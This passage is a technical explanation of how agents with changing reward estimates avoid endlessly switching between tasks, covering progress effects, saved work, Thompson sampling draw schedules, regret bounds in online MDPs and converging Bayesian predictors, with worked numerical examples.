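Progress on a task makes the agent less likely to abandon it, even without a threshold, because less work remains. Suppose two equally valuable projects each take ten steps, and each step subtracts 1 point from the agent's total reward. After k steps on one project, finishing it would subtract another 10 − k points, while doing the other would subtract 10. The agent therefore switches only if it comes to value the other project more than k points above the first. It compares only the effort still to come, so it isn't making the mistake of continuing because of past effort.

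If the scores of the two projects never differ by more than 3 points, an agent that has done three steps of one will finish it. The agent in the previous section kept switching between two designs for a program because their scores differed by 4 points after every swap, and a day's work on a design offset only 1 point of that difference. In a longer task, it would have stayed with one design if it had managed to work on it for four days.

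The protection depends on when the effort comes. If a project has nine easy steps that take 0.1 points of effort each and a last step that takes 9.1, the total is still 10. But finishing the first nine steps reduces the remaining effort by only 0.9 points, so the agent can still switch to a rival that looks better by 1 point just before the end. A dentist appointment follows this pattern, because booking is easy and nearly all the discomfort comes last.

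An agent that can return to unfinished work is safer still. If it keeps its progress on both ten-step projects, it will finish one within 19 steps, however often its preference changes, because it can take at most nine steps on each without finishing either. With five such projects, it needs at most 46 steps. To postpone forever, it would have to lose progress when it switches, keep finding new projects to start, or keep choosing to do nothing.

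### How often the agent switches

Switching does the most damage when it destroys everything the agent has done. Let p be the chance, at each step, of a switch that uses up the step and loses all progress, and let Eₙ be the average number of steps the agent needs to complete n steps in a row. To complete n, it must first complete n − 1 and then take one more step, and with probability p it has to start again. So

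Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ

With E₀ = 0, this gives

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

The table applies the formula to a ten-step task and shows how much the agent gains if it can save its work.

| Chance of a switch per step | No saved work | Work saved after step 5 | Work saved after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 115 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 124 | 20 |

The agent always finishes eventually if p is below 1, but the delay grows very quickly and depends as much on the length of the task as on p. At p = 0.1, a task of 100 steps takes about 376,000 steps on average, roughly 20,000 times as long as a task of ten. At p = 0.01, the 100-step task takes about 173 steps. As a rule of thumb, an agent that expects about one switch in the time the task should take needs a little less than twice that long. If switches are much more frequent, it may never finish in practice.

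Here p is the chance of a switch, and most updates may not cause one. If an update arrives every five steps on average and one update in ten changes the agent's preferred project, p is 0.02. If developers update the reward model only between tasks, p is zero during each task.

The formula also overestimates the time to finish when progress makes switching less attractive. Take the two ten-step projects again, and let the difference between their scores change to a random value between −5 and 5 at every step. Before the agent has done any work, the other project looks better half the time. After one step, the agent switches only if the other project looks better by more than 1, which happens 40% of the time. After five steps, the difference can never be large enough to make it switch. Even if every switch still destroys all progress, the agent finishes in about 19 steps on average. If the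 chance of switching stayed at one half, it would need 2,046. Large and frequent changes are therefore tolerable if the agent soon has less to gain by switching than it would lose by starting over.

### Acting on a random draw

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a well-studied method that can make an agent switch plans too often. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, draws one hypothesis at random according to these probabilities, and acts as if it were true. It therefore tries every option that could plausibly be best, and drops options as evidence against them grows. But each new draw can change which plan looks best, even if the agent has learned nothing since the last draw.

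*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo et al., 2017) describes an agent in the middle of a long chain of positions. The reward is at one end, and the agent considers both ends equally likely. It knows how its moves work, but it must travel N steps in one direction to learn whether the reward is there. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it moves left or right with equal probability each time.

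For N = 10 and episodes of ten steps, the agent reaches an end only if all ten tosses land the same way. It reaches the rewarded end in about one episode in 1,024. Russo and colleagues therefore say the first reward takes 2ᴺ episodes or more. The average should be closer to half that, because an agent that reached the empty end would know where to go in the next episode. Either way, the wait doubles with every step added to the chain.

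The wait is so long partly because each new episode puts the agent back in the middle. If it could continue from where it left off, a wrong turn would undo only one step of progress, and it would reach an end after N² steps on average, or 100 when N = 10.

The agent can avoid this problem by keeping one draw for a whole episode. It then walks straight to one end and can infer from what it finds there where the reward is, so it learns the best policy in one episode. This also saves computation, because the agent solves for the best policy once per episode instead of once per step. Russo and colleagues also tested an agent that had to learn how its moves worked. Drawing at every step worked better for this agent than for the first, but it still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the difference grew with the length of the chain.

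An agent that works without episodes needs another rule for when to draw again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent follows each draw for one "effective horizon", the smallest number of steps after which the remaining discount weights add up to less than a fraction ε of the total. Under exponential discounting, this is the smallest k for which γᵏ is less than ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent keeps each draw for 29 steps if γ = 0.9 and for 299 steps if γ = 0.99. Most of the discount weight in a plan made at one draw therefore falls before the next draw.

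Leike and colleagues gradually reduce ε to zero, so the agent keeps each draw for longer and longer. They prove that the expected gap between its policy and the best possible one shrinks to zero, provided that the true environment is among its hypotheses. They note that an agent that always follows the best plan under its full set of beliefs generally doesn't meet this standard, because it may not explore enough to overcome a bad starting assumption. An agent that changes its plans at well-spaced intervals can therefore learn more than one that never departs from its plan. Drawing at every step can also work, but the proof they cite requires a finite set of environments and stronger assumptions.

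If the draws concern what people want, an agent that keeps each draw for 29 steps may take that long to respond to a correction. A designer could let urgent corrections end a draw early, but each exception brings back some of the switching that the rule is meant to prevent. To show that total regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Akerlof warns that people who commit too strongly at the start may filter out information that contradicts their course, and he recommends limiting the initial commitment and supplying contrary information.

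### Guarantees when rewards keep changing

Some algorithms come with guarantees even if the reward function changes after every step. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, let an adversary choose the rewards, while the effects of actions stay fixed and known. The agent sees each reward function only after it has acted. Its regret is how much less it earns than the best single policy would have earned with the same rewards. In each state, their algorithm gives more weight to actions that would have done well so far. The bound on average regret per step shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and an environment where the effects of past choices fade within about two steps, the bound is about 0.15 after 10,000 steps and 0.015 after a million.

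The proof relies on the agent changing its policy slowly. After 10,000 steps, the probability of either action in a given state changes by less than half a percentage point per step, whatever the adversary does. Such an agent cannot keep abandoning its tasks forever if some fixed policy would keep finishing them profitably, because then its regret would not shrink. But Even-Dar and colleagues assume that the effects of earlier choices always fade, so the guarantee does not cover one-time opportunities or irreversible damage.

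*Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes* (Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, 2009) proves a similar result on condition that the changes in reward do not depend on what the agent does. A reward predictor may also break this condition, for example if an owner complains whenever the robot starts vacuuming.

A single fixed policy can also be too easy a standard. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that every fixed policy may do poorly if the rewards keep changing. "Dynamic regret" therefore compares the agent with a sequence of policies that can change as the rewards do. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the difficulty with a variation budget, which adds up the largest change in reward from each episode to the next. Ten changes of 0.1 use up the same budget as one change of 1, so the measure combines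 size and frequency. It doesn't distinguish ten changes in one direction from ten reversals, although reversals are what keep an agent from finishing.

Low regret is harder to achieve if the effects of actions can change as well as the rewards. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026), regret may then have to grow exponentially with the length of an episode. It grows more slowly if an adversary can interfere only at a few fixed steps.

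### When a settling predictor ends the problem

A reward predictor that converges eventually stops changing the agent's choice if one action is clearly best under the final rewards. If that action beats the next best by L with H steps left, the agent will choose it once every reward estimate stays within L/(2H) of its final value. With ten steps left and a lead of 0.5, the estimates must be within 0.025. If two projects are exactly tied under the final rewards, the estimates may keep changing their order, but once the difference in their scores stays below the penalty for one step of work, taking that step on either project is enough to keep the agent on it.

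How soon this happens depends on the data. A predictor that averages scores between 0 and 1 changes its estimate by at most 1/(n + 1) when it adds a new score to n old ones. After 40 scores, a single new one can no longer overturn a lead of 0.5 over ten steps, though several in the same direction still can. The predictor needs many more scores before its estimate is likely to be close to its final value. If the reward is the share of people who answer "yes" to a question, the predictor may need about 1,600 independent answers to be within 0.025 of the true share with 95% confidence. For a lead half as large, it would need four times as many. An agent with an important task to do early on has to act before it has that many answers.

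A Bayesian predictor offers some protection before its probabilities settle. In the earlier example with two bridges, the correct bridge was worth 10 and starting work at either site subtracted 4. If the person gives many unclear hints during construction instead of one answer, an agent that has started at A switches to B when its probability for A falls below 0.3. At 0.3, switching (10 × 0.7 − 4) and staying (10 × 0.3) are both worth 3. If the agent cannot reuse abandoned work, it switches back when the probability rises above 0.7.

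If the predictor's assumptions are correct, its expected future probability equals its present one. From 0.3 or below, the chance of ever reaching 0.7 is therefore at most 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, since a higher chance would make the average future probability exceed 0.3. The same limit applies in the other direction. If the probability of A starts at 0.6, the chance of ever switching is at most 4/7, and after each switch, the chance of another is at most 3/7. On average the agent switches at most once, and the chance of five or more switches is below 2%. Endless reversals would be strong evidence that the predictor's assumptions were wrong.

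Leike and colleagues use the same property to show that a Bayesian agent's probabilities settle in the long run. But the agent may never identify the true hypothesis, because several hypotheses can predict everything it observes under its policy.

Designers may not want the predictor to converge if people's wishes change. For systems that drift, Russo and colleagues suggest ignoring data older than a certain age or gradually reducing its weight. In one of their simulations, the agent moves its beliefs 1% of the way back to its starting assumptions at every step. If it tries an option at every step, its old evidence about that option never counts for more than about 100 observations, and each new observation can move the estimate by up to 0.01. These changes never stop, but with ten steps left, one step's change cannot overturn a lead of more than 0.2. This agent kept performing reasonably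 well as the system drifted, while one that assumed a fixed system got worse. If the drift is too fast, the agent's information is out of date before it can find the best action, and it may do better to explore less and accept an option that is good enough.
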